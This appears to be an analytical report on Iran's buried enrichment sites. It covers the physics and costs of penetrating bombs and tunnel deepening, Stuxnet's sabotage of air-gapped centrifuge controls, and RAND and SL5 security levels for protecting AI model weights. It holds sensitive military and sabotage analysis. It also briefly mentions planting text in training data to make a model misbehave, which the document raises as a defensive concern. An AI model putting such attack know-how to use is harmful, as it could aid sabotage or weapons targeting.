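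The replacement order cannot settle the question, because the Air Force published its documents on 12 February, before the war. The renewed American attack on Natanz cannot settle it either, because the damage there in late June was to roads and entrances, which smaller weapons can hit. Shallow bunkers also don't require a MOP.

Pickaxe Mountain was apparently untouched in both wars, according to Ynet. But a 7 March satellite image accompanying The Jerusalem Post's *Potential Iran strike plans include usage America's largest non-nuclear bomb* shows a destroyed vehicle at the site, so something may have hit the area without being aimed at the tunnels.

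Ynet's *Satellite images reveal suspicious activity at secret Iranian site* reports that by 22 April Iran had blocked the two eastern entrances with soil to keep vehicles out. Albright's institute thought Iran might have moved valuable equipment inside first. In May Iran added berms, rocks and other objects at Fordow.

These measures suggest that Iran was at least as worried about soldiers as about bombs. A raiding party could enter a tunnel that no bomb could reach and remove or destroy its contents. Soil at the entrance makes a raid slower and easier to notice, but it also keeps the owner out, so it suits storage better than a working plant.

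Ynet's *Iran’s 'insurance policy'?* (2026) reports that earth still covered the tunnel entrances at Isfahan on 29 June 2026 and that the institute saw no activity there. The closed entrances may suit both governments for now, because the earth protects the uranium stored there from a raid, and Iran would have to clear the earth in view of American satellites to get the uranium out.

### Shaping the shock wave

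In May 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for high-risk military research, asked companies and researchers for new ways to destroy buried targets. It wanted methods to "shape, steer, amplify, or suppress stress waves" inside materials, rather than a heavier or faster bomb. Replies were due by 26 June. This was only a request for information, and any resulting weapon would be a long way off.

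One of the subjects it listed was impedance matching. A material's impedance is its density multiplied by the speed of sound in it. When a wave passes from a material with impedance Z₁ into one with impedance Z₂, part of it bounces back. The stress that continues, as a fraction of the original, is

2Z₂ / (Z₁ + Z₂)

Granite has an impedance of about 13 million in standard units, and loose rubble might have 2 million. A shock going from granite into rubble therefore keeps only about 27 percent of its stress. When it re-enters granite on the other side, the stress rises by a factor of 1.7, to about 46 percent of its original value. So a layer of rubble more than halves the shock, even before counting losses to friction. A warhead that avoided such losses would do more damage at the same depth.

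At the roof of a tunnel, the wave meets air, whose impedance is almost zero, so nearly all of the wave bounces back and changes from a push into a pull. Rock is roughly ten times weaker when pulled than when squeezed, so slabs can break off the roof even if the original shock was too weak to crush it. DARPA is presumably referring to this kind of effect when it writes of controlling how failure starts and spreads.

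Steering the shock downward would also increase its reach, though perhaps not by enough. An ordinary explosion spreads in all directions. If all the energy went into a cone 60 degrees wide, the stress inside the cone would match that from a charge 15 times as large. By the cube-root rule, the MOP's reach below the burst would grow about 2.5 times, from 8–11 meters to 20–27 meters. To threaten a hall at 80 meters, the MOP's energy would have to go into a beam only about 8 to 13 degrees wide and stay that narrow through cracked natural rock.

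Those figures are rough, and they assume that a tunnel fails at the same stress as it would under an ordinary shock. A more efficient way of breaking the roof might require less stress. Military Times suggests that success could also lead to smaller bombs, which a variety of aircraft could carry.

In June the Air Force also approached defense companies about the NGP, nine months after issuing the prototype contract. Boeing owns much of the MOP's design and software, which makes it hard for other firms to compete. For the NGP, the Air Force wants the right to have other companies develop and improve every part of the weapon. Some of the American effort therefore concerns suppliers and is unrelated to how deep Iran digs.

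### The 2026 building surge

CSIS found that Iran did more construction at Pickaxe Mountain in 2026 than at any earlier time. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez et al., 2026) compares six years of satellite images, up to 9 August, of five places at the site and the roads between them. The images show unprecedented activity on the roads, as well as work on the entrances and security. *Iran's Nuclear Site Sees Construction Surge Days After Trump Strike Threat* (ABP Live, 2026) quotes the analysts' conclusion that the site had shifted from digging toward "probable internal construction."

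The increase in traffic may partly reflect the construction schedule. Albright's institute had reported in late 2025 that the tunnels were nearly finished, after several years of steady work. Once a tunnel is finished, builders have to bring in concrete, cables, pipes and machinery, so traffic would have increased about then even in peacetime. But Iran kept building even though it was at war for much of the period, which suggests that the site had become more urgent with its existing enrichment plants in ruins.

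In June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported an Israeli intelligence assessment that Iran might have moved thousands of centrifuges into the tunnels. Trump said in July that Iran "may have" done so. CSIS could not confirm or rule out the assessment, and thought the underground plant might not yet be ready for enrichment. Iran says no nuclear activity is taking place there. The many later reports of "thousands of centrifuges" seem to repeat the same Israeli claim, so they are not additional evidence for it.

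Storing centrifuges under Pickaxe Mountain does not require the large ventilation shafts that running them would. If Iran wants to enrich uranium there, it will have to add those shafts, which would give the site some of Fordow's weaknesses unless Iran finds a better way to protect them.

### Threats against the site

The United States has plans to strike Pickaxe Mountain, a source told CNN, but it is unclear whether they would work. The source said that Pentagon staff had held a "planning sprint" on attacking underground sites and that the effort was continuing. By October the options included the GBU-43 Massive Ordnance Air Blast bomb (MOAB), a very large bomb that is not a penetrator. Another source told CNN that its main benefit would be psychological, because the president had no munitions that could reach the necessary depth. Trump said that month that the United States could "knock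 it out fast."

*US-Israeli war machine cannot destroy Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, agrees with the skeptics, claiming that the site's depth and geology put it beyond the reach of available weapons. Iran has an interest in discouraging an attack, and American officials who want new bombs have an interest in saying that the old ones are inadequate. The physics still supports both sides' claims about the halls, but it does not show that the entrances are safe.

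On 26 November Trump said that the United States would "absolutely" hit the Pickaxe Mountain site if it resumed strikes, but that it hadn't seen "any real activity there." This is hard to reconcile with the CSIS images or with his September remark about "a little activity." He may have meant nuclear work, not construction, or activity may have fallen since August. Rai's *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume* (2026) and Khaama Press' *Trump Warns Iran Over Possible US Strike on Pickaxe Mountain* both treat an attack as a possibility, and the latter notes that inspectors have never been inside.

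### What did the strikes cause?

The best candidate for a site Iran started because of the strikes is near Behjatabad, halfway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain. Cook (2026) reports in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* that visible work began in December 2025, six months after the strikes. A road appeared in January, an eastern tunnel in April and a western one about two months later. By 24 November 2026 the site had at least four active tunnel entrances, a perimeter wall and what looked like a store for explosives. Albright's institute called the pace unusually fast and expects the finished site to cover about 19 square miles (49 square kilometers).

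The site's purpose is unknown. Sam Lair, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, told Cook that it might be a missile base, because its location and entrances look like those of other bases. The institute said it could not rule out a nuclear purpose. Satellite images don't show planning, so Iran may have planned the site before June 2025.

The strikes probably changed how Iran protects the tunnel openings at Pickaxe Mountain, and perhaps how fast it works there, but not how deep it builds. Iran chose the mountain in 2020 and had dug most of the tunnels before the strikes. No published evidence shows that it then moved the halls deeper, and it had little reason to, since they were already beyond the MOP's reach.

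The effects of the June 2025 strikes are also hard to separate from those of later events. In early 2026 Iran had good reason to expect another attack, and from the end of February it was under attack. The concrete slabs of 2025 are the easiest to connect with the June strikes. By the time the soil barriers went up and construction surged, Iran was reacting to a year of threats and bombing.

### Burying more than nuclear sites

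Other countries are also putting more underground. Park (2026) argues in *Bunker Busters*, an analysis CSIS published in October, that bunker-busting bombs used to be a niche weapon for a few special targets. Park says they have become mainstream because America's adversaries responded to its precision weapons by hardening and burying many of their activities.

Once a bomb could reliably hit a particular building, governments could no longer count on the bomber missing, so burial became more attractive, even against bombs that penetrated very little. The growing number of buried targets then increased demand for penetrators.

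North Korea hides nuclear sites, missile launchers and artillery in bunkers and tunnels, according to Military Times. Precision weapons may have encouraged it to dig more, but they cannot be why it started. China also keeps some of its land-based missiles in mountain tunnels. It began digging during the Cold War because it feared nuclear attack, so American precision weapons could have prompted only the later tunnels.

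## What does another round cost the defender and the attacker?

Adding 50 meters of hard rock overhead might cost a defender between $3 million and $20 million, and no conventional bomb could bore through it. Attacking the openings costs the attacker far less than boring through, and the two sides' costs of attacking and defending them may be roughly equal.

The cost-exchange ratio is the amount an attacker must spend to offset each dollar the defender spends on protection. If a defender spends $10 million on a deeper tunnel and the attacker must spend $30 million to threaten the site again, the ratio is 3. A ratio above 1 favors the defender, but a rich attacker can keep paying at that ratio for a long time. The United States, for example, spends dozens of times as much on its armed forces as Iran does.

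### What a MOP costs

The Air Force has not published a price for a single MOP. The U.S. Air Force's *Procurement of Ammunition, Air Force* (2025), the budget book for the year after the strikes, leaves the bomb's quantity and unit cost blank. ThePricer, a consumer website, gives $3.5 million as the best-known estimate but says it is not official.

Older documents allow a rough check of the price per bomb. The U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2014) shows $57.5 million of ammunition money put into the program by March 2014. Trevithick (2026), in *New GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator Parts Reverse Engineered From ATACMS Ballistic Missile*, reports that Boeing had delivered at least 20 bombs by 2015. That makes about $2.9 million each. The real price may have been higher, because some of the 20 may be among the 21 test articles paid for by the development budget.

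Replacements seem to cost more. In August 2025 the Pentagon asked to move $123 million within its budget to replace weapons used in the June strikes. Air & Space Forces Magazine says the money was for MOPs, but Militarnyi's *US Air Force Wants to Purchase New GBU-57 MOP Bunker-Penetrating Bombs* says it also covered small guided bombs and missiles. If the whole sum went on 14 MOPs, each would cost $8.8 million.

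The Boeing restocking deal of early 2026 is worth more than $100 million, according to Military Times' *US Air Force buying more bunker buster bombs after Iran nuclear strikes* (2026). Officials blacked out the exact cost and the number of bombs, but a ticked box elsewhere in the document gives the lower limit on cost. Defence Blog's *U.S. Air Force funds bunker buster bomb production support* reports a Boeing contract of up to $61.5 million for tail kits, containers and fittings, which may be part of the same deal. The government buys the warhead cases separately because it owns their design and can have companies compete to make them. A range of $3.5 million to $9 million per bomb fits all these figures.

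Some websites give a far higher price, such as the more than $370 million a bomb in VietTimes' *Thiếu hụt bom xuyên hầm GBU-57, Mỹ khó tấn công*. The budget rules this out. The yearly amounts in HigherGov's *Massive Ordnance Penetrator (MOP)*, a database of federal spending, add up to about $153 million for all MOP purchases from 2014 through the 2026 request. Adding the earlier $57.5 million brings the total to $211 million, less than the claimed price of one bomb. Even with development costs up to 2014 included, dividing the total by just 20 bombs gives about $35 million each. The $370 million may be a garbled total for the program.

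Development cost more than the bombs did. By 2014 the Air Force had budgeted $341.5 million for development, including $195.8 million for Boeing's work on the weapon. It had budgeted another $156 million in related B-2 accounts. The U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010) had projected a development total of $157 million. The 2012 redesign and later upgrades probably explain much of the increase.

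The attacker also has to dig, because it needs underground targets for testing its bombs. Building these targets and fitting them with instruments took $81.5 million of the $341.5 million. The U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) shows a request for another $77 million for 2020 to upgrade the MOP, nearly half of it for targets.

### What it costs to dig

Norway has some of the clearest prices for hard-rock tunnels because it has built so many. The 24.5-kilometer Lærdal road tunnel, which opened in 2000, cost about 1.1 billion kroner, or roughly $5,000 a meter (a little under $10,000 in today's money). Parts of it lie under more than a kilometer of rock, so great depth need not make a tunnel expensive.

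Large halls cost more per cubic meter because a wide roof needs more support. For the 1994 Winter Olympics, Norwegian crews dug an ice hockey arena 61 meters wide into a hill at Gjøvik, removing about 140,000 cubic meters of rock. The finished arena, including the fittings, cost about 135 million kroner, or around $300 per cubic meter in today's money. At that rate, a hall of 19,500 cubic meters, the estimated size of Fordow's main hall, would cost about $6 million, roughly the price of one MOP.

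These prices are probably too low for a secret military site. Norway has good rock and experienced contractors, and a road tunnel needs no blast doors. Sanctions can make machinery more expensive, although wages in Iran are much lower than in Norway. A range of $10,000 to $50,000 per meter of tunnel allows for a fivefold increase.

The best-documented military case is the Cheyenne Mountain Complex in Colorado, which the United States built in the 1960s as a command post for the air defense of North America. It cost about $142 million, or some $1.4 billion today. Workers removed around 693,000 tons of granite, or about 240,000 cubic meters. At the Gjøvik price, excavating this much would cost about $70 million, or 5 percent of the $1.4 billion. Even if the digging cost several times as much, most of the money went on what was inside the mountain, such as buildings on steel springs, generators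 and electronics. A command post on the surface would need much of that equipment too.

### The price of 50 more meters

To put 50 more meters of rock over a site under a 30-degree slope, a defender has to extend each tunnel 87 meters farther into the mountain. A site with four tunnels, all from the same side, would need about 350 meters of digging, which would cost $3.5 million at the Norwegian price and about $17 million at five times that.

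Once the halls are under the ridge, tunneling farther in adds no more rock overhead, so the tunnels have to slope downward to go deeper. At a gradient of one in ten, 50 meters of depth takes 500 meters of tunnel. Four such tunnels would cost $20 million to $100 million. The defender could save most of this by sloping only one or two of them and connecting the rest underground.

The attacker would need a bomb that goes 50 meters deeper than the MOP. By Young's equation, a bomb of the MOP's width and speed would have to weigh about 450 tonnes and be over 200 meters long to do this in medium-strength rock. A fully loaded B-2 weighs less than half as much. In Michigan Public's *Why America's giant bunker-busting bombs may have failed to reach their target* (2025), the journalist Geoff Brumfiel calculates a greater depth for the MOP, 7.9 meters instead of 4.4. With his figure, the new bomb would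 still weigh more than 200 tonnes.

A bigger explosion would not help much either, because the reach of the shock grows only with the cube root of the explosive's mass. Extending that reach by 50 meters would take 400 to 900 tonnes of explosive, and only a nuclear weapon could deliver that much energy.

No cost ratio exists for boring through the extra rock, because the attacker can't buy a weapon that does it. Raymond Jeanloz, a physicist who helped write the National Research Council's 2005 study, told Brumfiel that one of its major conclusions was that it is "cheaper and easier for someone to dig deeper" than to penetrate to that depth.

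In soft ground a better bomb is at least conceivable. The attacker would pay to develop it once, while the defender would have to deepen every site, so the comparison depends on the number of targets. If developing the new bomb cost as much as developing the MOP had by 2014, that would equal the cost of deepening about 20 sites at $17 million each, or nearly 100 at $3.5 million each. Iran alone doesn't have that many nuclear sites, but the United States also has to consider North Korean, Chinese and Russian bunkers.

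### Bombs, bombers and campaigns

At Fordow the United States avoided the rock by bombing the ventilation shafts. Another 50 meters of rock would have added nothing to the cost of the attack, as long as the shafts stayed open. To calculate a cost ratio for such an attack, one has to compare its cost with the cost of digging the whole site.

Assume that this cost $50 million, for a kilometer of tunnels and halls at $50,000 a meter, and that 12 MOPs put the site out of use. The table shows how the ratio between the defender's and attacker's costs changes with which costs are counted.

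| What is counted | Cost to the attacker | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 12 MOPs | $42–105 million | 0.8–2 |
| The MOPs and the flying hours of six B-2s | $64–127 million | 1.3–2.5 |
| The MOPs and 12 new B-21s to carry them | about $8.5 billion | 170 |
| The first 100 hours of the 2026 air campaign | $3.7 billion | 74 |
| The first 12 days of the 2026 air campaign | $16.5 billion | 330 |

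The cost of flying hours assumes a 36-hour round trip at $100,000 per hour for each aircraft. The bomber price is the Air Force's target for the B-21, an average of $550 million in 2010 dollars, or nearly $700 million in 2022 dollars. The campaign figures come from CSIS's *$3.7 Billion* and *Iran War Cost Estimate Update*, which estimate the cost of Operation Epic Fury.

For a government that already owns the bombers and is deciding whether to attack, the first two rows are closest to the real cost. It should also count the risk of losing an aircraft. If each of six bombers had a 1 percent chance of being shot down, the expected loss would be $42 million at the B-21's price, the same as the cost of the 12 bombs at their lower price. The B-21's price understates the loss of a B-2, because the United States has only about 20 B-2s and no longer makes them.

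The bombers' purchase price matters when a government is deciding how many to buy. Nobody would buy 12 bombers for one target, so only a small part of their cost should be assigned to each target. But buried targets affect how many aircraft the Air Force needs. A B-2 carries two MOPs, and Trevithick reports that the smaller B-21 will probably carry only one. If so, replacing B-2s with B-21s would double the number of aircraft needed for the same attack, unless a B-21 can carry two of the lighter NGPs.

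Likewise, only part of a campaign's cost should be attributed to a bunker, since most of the money is spent on other targets. But the American bombers flew to Fordow after Israel had spent more than a week destroying air defenses. Even 1 percent of the $16.5 billion in the table would be $165 million, more than the cost of all 12 bombs.

### What burial costs besides rock

Building underground delays the date when a site becomes useful. If a plant worth $500 million has to wait two years for its tunnels, the delay costs about $50 million at 5 percent interest, more than the extra rock in the example above. For a weapons program, losing two years may matter far more than the money. Most of the delay comes from going underground at all, and lengthening a tunnel by 87 meters might add only another month.

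Buried plants also tend to be small. Iran designed Fordow for about 3,000 centrifuges, while it planned for about 50,000 in the cut-and-cover halls at Natanz. Matching Natanz would have taken around 17 Fordows.

Burial also makes a site harder to work in. At the newer complex under Pickaxe Mountain, every machine, worker and truckload of concrete has to pass through one of four entrances. Machines that would need only a wall fan on the surface need long air ducts underground. A fire or rockfall that blocks a tunnel can stop work throughout the site. More entrances would make work easier but would be harder to hide and guard.

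The site still depends on things outside the mountain, such as power lines, roads, water supplies and the factories that make its equipment. An attacker can disrupt these without reaching the halls. Generators inside protect against a power cut, but they need fuel, air and an exhaust. A defender who buries those supplies too must pay for more halls and more openings.

### How long each side takes

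Time may constrain both sides more than money does. Documents Israel seized show that Iran planned to build Fordow in two and a half years, but it began enriching uranium there around the end of 2011, about a decade after the planned start, with a long break in between. The tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain took about five years and still need fitting out.

The MOP took about seven years from the start of development in 2004 to its entry into service in 2011. The Air Force had based its development on an urgent request from 2007, resubmitted in 2009, so the push for the bomb began before the rush over Fordow. The bomb and the plant were ready at about the same time, but the bomb still could not get through the mountain. If the NGP also takes seven years, counting from the first request to industry in 2024, it will arrive in about 2031.

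Extending the tunnels is much quicker than building a new site. Crews who drill and blast through sound rock typically advance a few meters a day. At 3 meters a day, they could add the extra 87 meters to each of the four tunnels in about a month if they worked on all four at once.

Even replacing the bombs used in one night takes longer than that. The first new tail kits are due in January 2028, two and a half years after the strikes, and Boeing's $61.5 million contract ends sometime between September 2028 and May 2030. Such delays are common. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* says that the immediate problem is "not money, but time," because munitions generally arrive two to four years after the contract.

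More money would have had little effect on the MOP's schedule. Boeing owns the tail kit's design and in August 2025 refused to sell the rights. According to Trevithick, the Air Force estimates that a new tail kit would take five years to design and certify. The government did copy one important part using technology from an Army missile, which saved four years of design work.

Until the new bombs arrive, each remaining one is worth more to the United States than its purchase price. The size of the stock is secret, but TWZ's *New Fuzes For GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrators Requested By USAF* reports that General David Allvin, then the Air Force's chief of staff, said in June 2025 that it was growing. VietTimes cites estimates of 6 to 15 remaining bombs. If these are right, the United States has enough for at most one more attack on the scale of Fordow, and an enemy with two such sites could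 expect one of them to survive the first night of strikes.

The Project On Government Oversight, an American watchdog group, argues in *The American Military's Center of Gravity Report* that Congress should consider replacement times as well as cost ratios when it funds munitions. For the MOP, replacement time probably matters more than the cost ratio.

### Closing the entrances again and again

An attacker that is losing the race to reach deeper halls can instead close the entrances, and strike again whenever the defender reopens them. Smaller weapons can do this cheaply. The Air Force expected to pay about $238,000 for a 5,000-pound penetrating warhead in 2026, and its satellite guidance kits cost about $84,000 on average. Together they would cost roughly $320,000, not including the fuse.

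If each entrance takes two bombs, closing four entrances costs about $2.6 million. Closing them every month for a year would take $31 million in bombs, less than the price of 12 MOPs. The defender could clear the rubble for less than the bombs cost, but would have to do it under observation and could not use the site in the meantime.

The defender could also add entrances. An entrance with 300 meters of new tunnel would cost $3 million to $15 million, while the attacker would need two more bombs, costing $640,000 in total, each time it closed the site. The attacker could therefore close the new entrance between 5 and 23 times before spending as much as the defender, so digging near the surface has no clear cost advantage over bombing.

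This works less well against stored uranium, as at Isfahan, than against a working plant. The attacker also has to notice each reopening and keep getting aircraft over the site. If the defender rebuilds its air defenses, the attacker may again need expensive bombers to carry the cheap bombs.

The attacker's main burden may be political, because the defender pays to bury a site once, while the attacker has to choose war again for each strike. The United States was willing to do this against Iran, and it attacked Natanz again in 2026. Even if the bombs cost little, closing a tunnel every month would be far more dangerous against a country that could hit back hard at American cities or bases.

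## Does cutting computers off from outside networks protect a site from sabotage?

An air gap makes sabotage harder but does not reliably prevent it. Stuxnet, hostile software that most accounts attribute to the United States and Israel, apparently reached the computers that controlled the centrifuges at Natanz in about 2009, even though they had no internet connection. Iran therefore can't have isolated them in response to Stuxnet, though people often assume it did. Some AI companies are now helping to plan their own isolated networks, which would be harder to run than the one at Natanz because AI development needs so much outside data.

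### What still has to cross the gap

An air gap stops remote attackers from logging in, looking around, changing their plan or copying files out. Hostile software that gets inside has to work without further instructions, so its makers need to know in advance what equipment it will find. They may never learn exactly what it did.

A working site that is cut off from outside networks still needs software updates, data for its engineers and spare parts for its machines, and people still enter and leave every day. Any of these can bring in something harmful, and the person carrying it may not know. The site can limit and inspect what comes in, but blocking everything would eventually stop work.

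Spare parts are a good example, because a device that someone has tampered with is just as dangerous on an isolated network. A foreign intelligence service reportedly sabotaged some of the Turkish equipment that controlled motor speeds at Natanz's pilot plant, according to Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*

### What Stuxnet did at Natanz

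Stuxnet was designed to take over the industrial controllers that set the speed of centrifuge motors. For short periods, weeks apart, it would speed the centrifuges up or slow them down while hiding the change from the operators. The highest speed in its instructions was about the speed at which the centrifuges' aluminum rotors break.

An earlier version interfered with valves instead. It was apparently active by late 2007, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). It affected only a third of the cascades, the linked groups of centrifuges, in a section of the plant. That could have damaged many machines without destroying enough to make the operators suspicious. *To kill a centrifuge*, by Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, calls the later attack on motor speeds comparatively simple.

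Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, about 12 percent of the 8,692 it had installed by November 2009. Up to 10 percent normally broke each year, but at that rate only about 220 would have failed in three months. By February 2010 Iran had also disconnected 1,804 centrifuges, which made up 11 of the 18 cascades in one section.

Stuxnet probably caused these losses. Its code gives a normal motor speed of 1,064 cycles per second, the figure a government official had given for this type of centrifuge in 2008. But Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the devices Stuxnet looked for. The centrifuges in the worst-hit section might also have been badly made, although that would not explain why they ran so long before failing.

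Iranian officials disagreed about the damage. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said in November 2010 that hostile software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges." Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said staff had found the virus in time to prevent any harm. Ahmadinejad's statement is more credible because it was embarrassing, but he had a reason to understate the damage.

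### How much time did Iran lose?

Stuxnet probably delayed the plant's expansion by months, but there is little evidence that it delayed Iran's accumulation of enriched uranium. Production of low-enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, while the centrifuges were breaking, and stayed at the higher level. It might have risen further without Stuxnet, since the centrifuges were producing much less than their designers intended.

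Albright's institute reached a similar conclusion in February 2011. Dawn quotes it as saying that the attack delayed the plant's expansion in 2010 but "did not stop it or even delay the continued buildup" of low-enriched uranium. Iran Times adds that many cascades were out of use for months.

According to the same assessment, losing 1,000 machines may have mattered more than it seems, because Iran might have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type. With 9,000 installed, it would have had enough for 3,000 to 6,000 more, and replacing the broken ones would have used a sixth to a third of that.

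Other researchers are more skeptical of Stuxnet's impact. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) calls the evidence for it "circumstantial and inconclusive" and argues that the attack may have benefited Iran on balance. The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, quotes Jon Lindsay of the University of Toronto as saying that Stuxnet at best slowed enrichment temporarily. Cato also notes that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013.

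That growth shows that Stuxnet did not cripple the program, but it could still have caused a delay of several months, which would be easy to miss in a five-year total. Enrichment at Natanz also halted without explanation in November 2010, and Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, thought Stuxnet might have been the cause. Researchers had discovered Stuxnet that summer, so Iran may have stopped the machines itself while it cleaned its computers.

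### Did Iran respond by isolating its computers?

Iran's air gaps came before Stuxnet, so Stuxnet is better described as at least partly an American and Israeli response to them than as the reason for them. If its makers had been able to control the attack over the internet, they would not have needed software that could work without instructions.

The attackers also needed detailed knowledge of the plant. If Natanz was the target, they must have known which equipment controlled its motors, which even the IAEA's inspectors did not know. The June 2025 attack on Fordow also depended on detailed knowledge, in that case of the ventilation shafts.

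Iran probably tightened its security after Stuxnet, but there is little public evidence of it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?* quotes Barzashka's view that Stuxnet made Iran more cautious about protecting its nuclear sites, which made later software attacks harder. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013) reports her argument that it also revealed weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Her argument is plausible, but neither article identifies a specific change to Iran's networks, suppliers or personnel checks.

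The best-documented change in suppliers was forced on Iran. In 2002 or 2003, the German company Siemens sold Iran controllers of the type that Stuxnet later targeted. Siemens stopped selling them to Iran after the IAEA found that Iran had probably diverted them to its nuclear program. Iran would then have had to get any more through smugglers, which probably made it harder to check them for tampering.

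In April 2021, the saboteurs took another route and cut off electricity at Natanz. Iranian officials initially denied that the attack had harmed the plant but later admitted that it had damaged centrifuges. Albright told The Intercept (2021) that he thought the aim was to destroy centrifuges, since power alone is easy to restore. A blackout that also disables the backup supply can destroy centrifuges even if the control computers aren't connected to an outside network.

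Iran's clearest response to sabotage was to build the newer tunnels and security perimeter at Pickaxe Mountain. These may keep out intruders, but they do not make the software or spare parts safer.

### RAND's five security levels for AI

The most valuable files at an AI company are its models' weights, the numbers a model learns during training, which contain most of its abilities. Anyone who steals them can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organization RAND (2024), defines five levels of security for weights, based partly on interviews with 32 experts. The table lists the attackers each level should stop and some of its measures for storing the weights.

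| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | How the company keeps the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Inside the company, with basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Only on servers, never on employees' own machines |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | On dedicated machines, with restricted ways of using them |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | In physically separate systems, with hardware limits on output |
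| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | On a completely isolated network, except when serving customers |

The limit on output at SL4 makes weights slow to steal even if an attacker gets inside. RAND suggests allowing no more than about 5 percent of the weights' size to leave in a year, so a full copy would take about 20 years. For a 2-terabyte model, that limit is about 3 kilobytes, or roughly 500 words of plain text, per second. This would keep about 130 people reading continuously, while a popular chatbot has many millions of users.

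A company could run more copies, each with its own limit. But an attacker who controlled 20 copies could take a different part of the weights from each and have the whole set within a year. RAND says finding the right threshold needs more research. Some of its experts considered output limits extremely useful, while others thought they would not work and would severely restrict legitimate use.

RAND designed its security levels to prevent theft, and explicitly left the integrity and availability of models out of scope. A saboteur doesn't need to get a large file out, and a limit on output doesn't stop harmful data or faulty parts from coming in. Complete isolation and careful checks on suppliers help against both theft and sabotage, but the levels don't measure how well a site would withstand sabotage.

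The experts also disagreed widely about what the highest levels require. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

### Work toward SL5 in 2025 and 2026

The main public effort is the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025. It includes security staff from AI companies, data center operators and former government officials. The group wants companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Unlike RAND's work, the draft is meant to prevent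 sabotage as well as theft.

The draft describes an air-gapped network that can include several offices and data centers, joined by encrypted links. Inside it, the weights stay in smaller "weight enclaves," which run only approved code and physically limit how much data can leave. Each enclave must be in a single facility. Enclaves may not be directly networked to each other, so large transfers between them have to travel on encrypted storage devices under guard.

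This was still only a plan in March 2026, and the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. According to the draft, current commercial AI chips do not meet its requirements. For example, makers do not design the chips' security features to withstand physical attack. The necessary protections must be added before manufacturing begins, so a company that waits until it needs them will get them years too late.

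Everyday practice may be much further behind. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, says that weights are sometimes still on researchers' laptops, which would not meet even SL2. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach the highest level. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* acknowledges that companies would also need to stay productive and competitive.

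### What isolation would cost an AI company

Outside data would be harder to keep out of an AI data center than out of Natanz, because a centrifuge plant can run for years on much the same instructions, while AI developers constantly need new data. Someone could plant text or code in that data to make a model misbehave later. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate area until it passes automatic screening, with people reviewing suspicious items. But they admit that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

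People could check only a tiny part of the training data. RAND mentions a rumor that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was trained on more than 10 terabytes. If it were all plain text, that would be about 1.7 trillion words, which would take one person about 56,000 working years to read at 250 words a minute. Even if automatic screening flagged only 1 percent, reviewing that would take 560 working years.

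Isolation would also slow down the staff. The draft bans writing and running code interactively inside the enclaves, so researchers would have to test each program elsewhere and get it approved first. Only people with the highest clearance could enter secure areas without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present. Private companies may be unable to vet employees thoroughly enough without the government's help.

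Staff would still carry some valuable knowledge out of an isolated site. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the methods behind a model are spread across code, messages and people's memories. An employee can reveal some of them in a short conversation, so a company can't lock the methods in an enclave as it can the model's weights.

Limiting each enclave to one facility could limit the size of training runs. Sites that train a model together usually have to exchange large updates frequently. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative alternative, carrying updates between sites once a day on physical storage, but acknowledge that such training may be infeasible. Putting all the chips in one place protects them better from hackers but makes them easier to disable with one physical attack.

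A model that serves customers can't be completely isolated, because it has to receive questions and send back answers. RAND therefore makes an exception for such models at SL5 and says that protecting them to the same standard needs more research. A company could sell access to an older model and keep its best one isolated, but it would lose what customers would have paid for the better model.

That loss may be acceptable if a company would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The task force's main example is a company close to fully automating its own AI research. Even then, isolation could make breakdowns last longer. At SL5, RAND would bar engineers from connecting outside devices to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault.

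### How this differs from the contest over depth

Improving a software defense can be much cheaper than deepening a tunnel, because once someone writes a patch, every site with the same software can use it at little extra cost. If a patch costs $1 million to develop and 20 sites use it, that is $50,000 per site, while another 50 meters of rock might cost $3.5 million to $17 million per site.

A MOP can be used only once, but the next one works just as well against the same kind of rock. An attacker can use a software flaw many times while it remains secret, but the flaw can lose most of its value within weeks of its discovery. Stuxnet was apparently active for more than two years before anyone identified it. After that, security companies could study its code and tell customers how to detect it.

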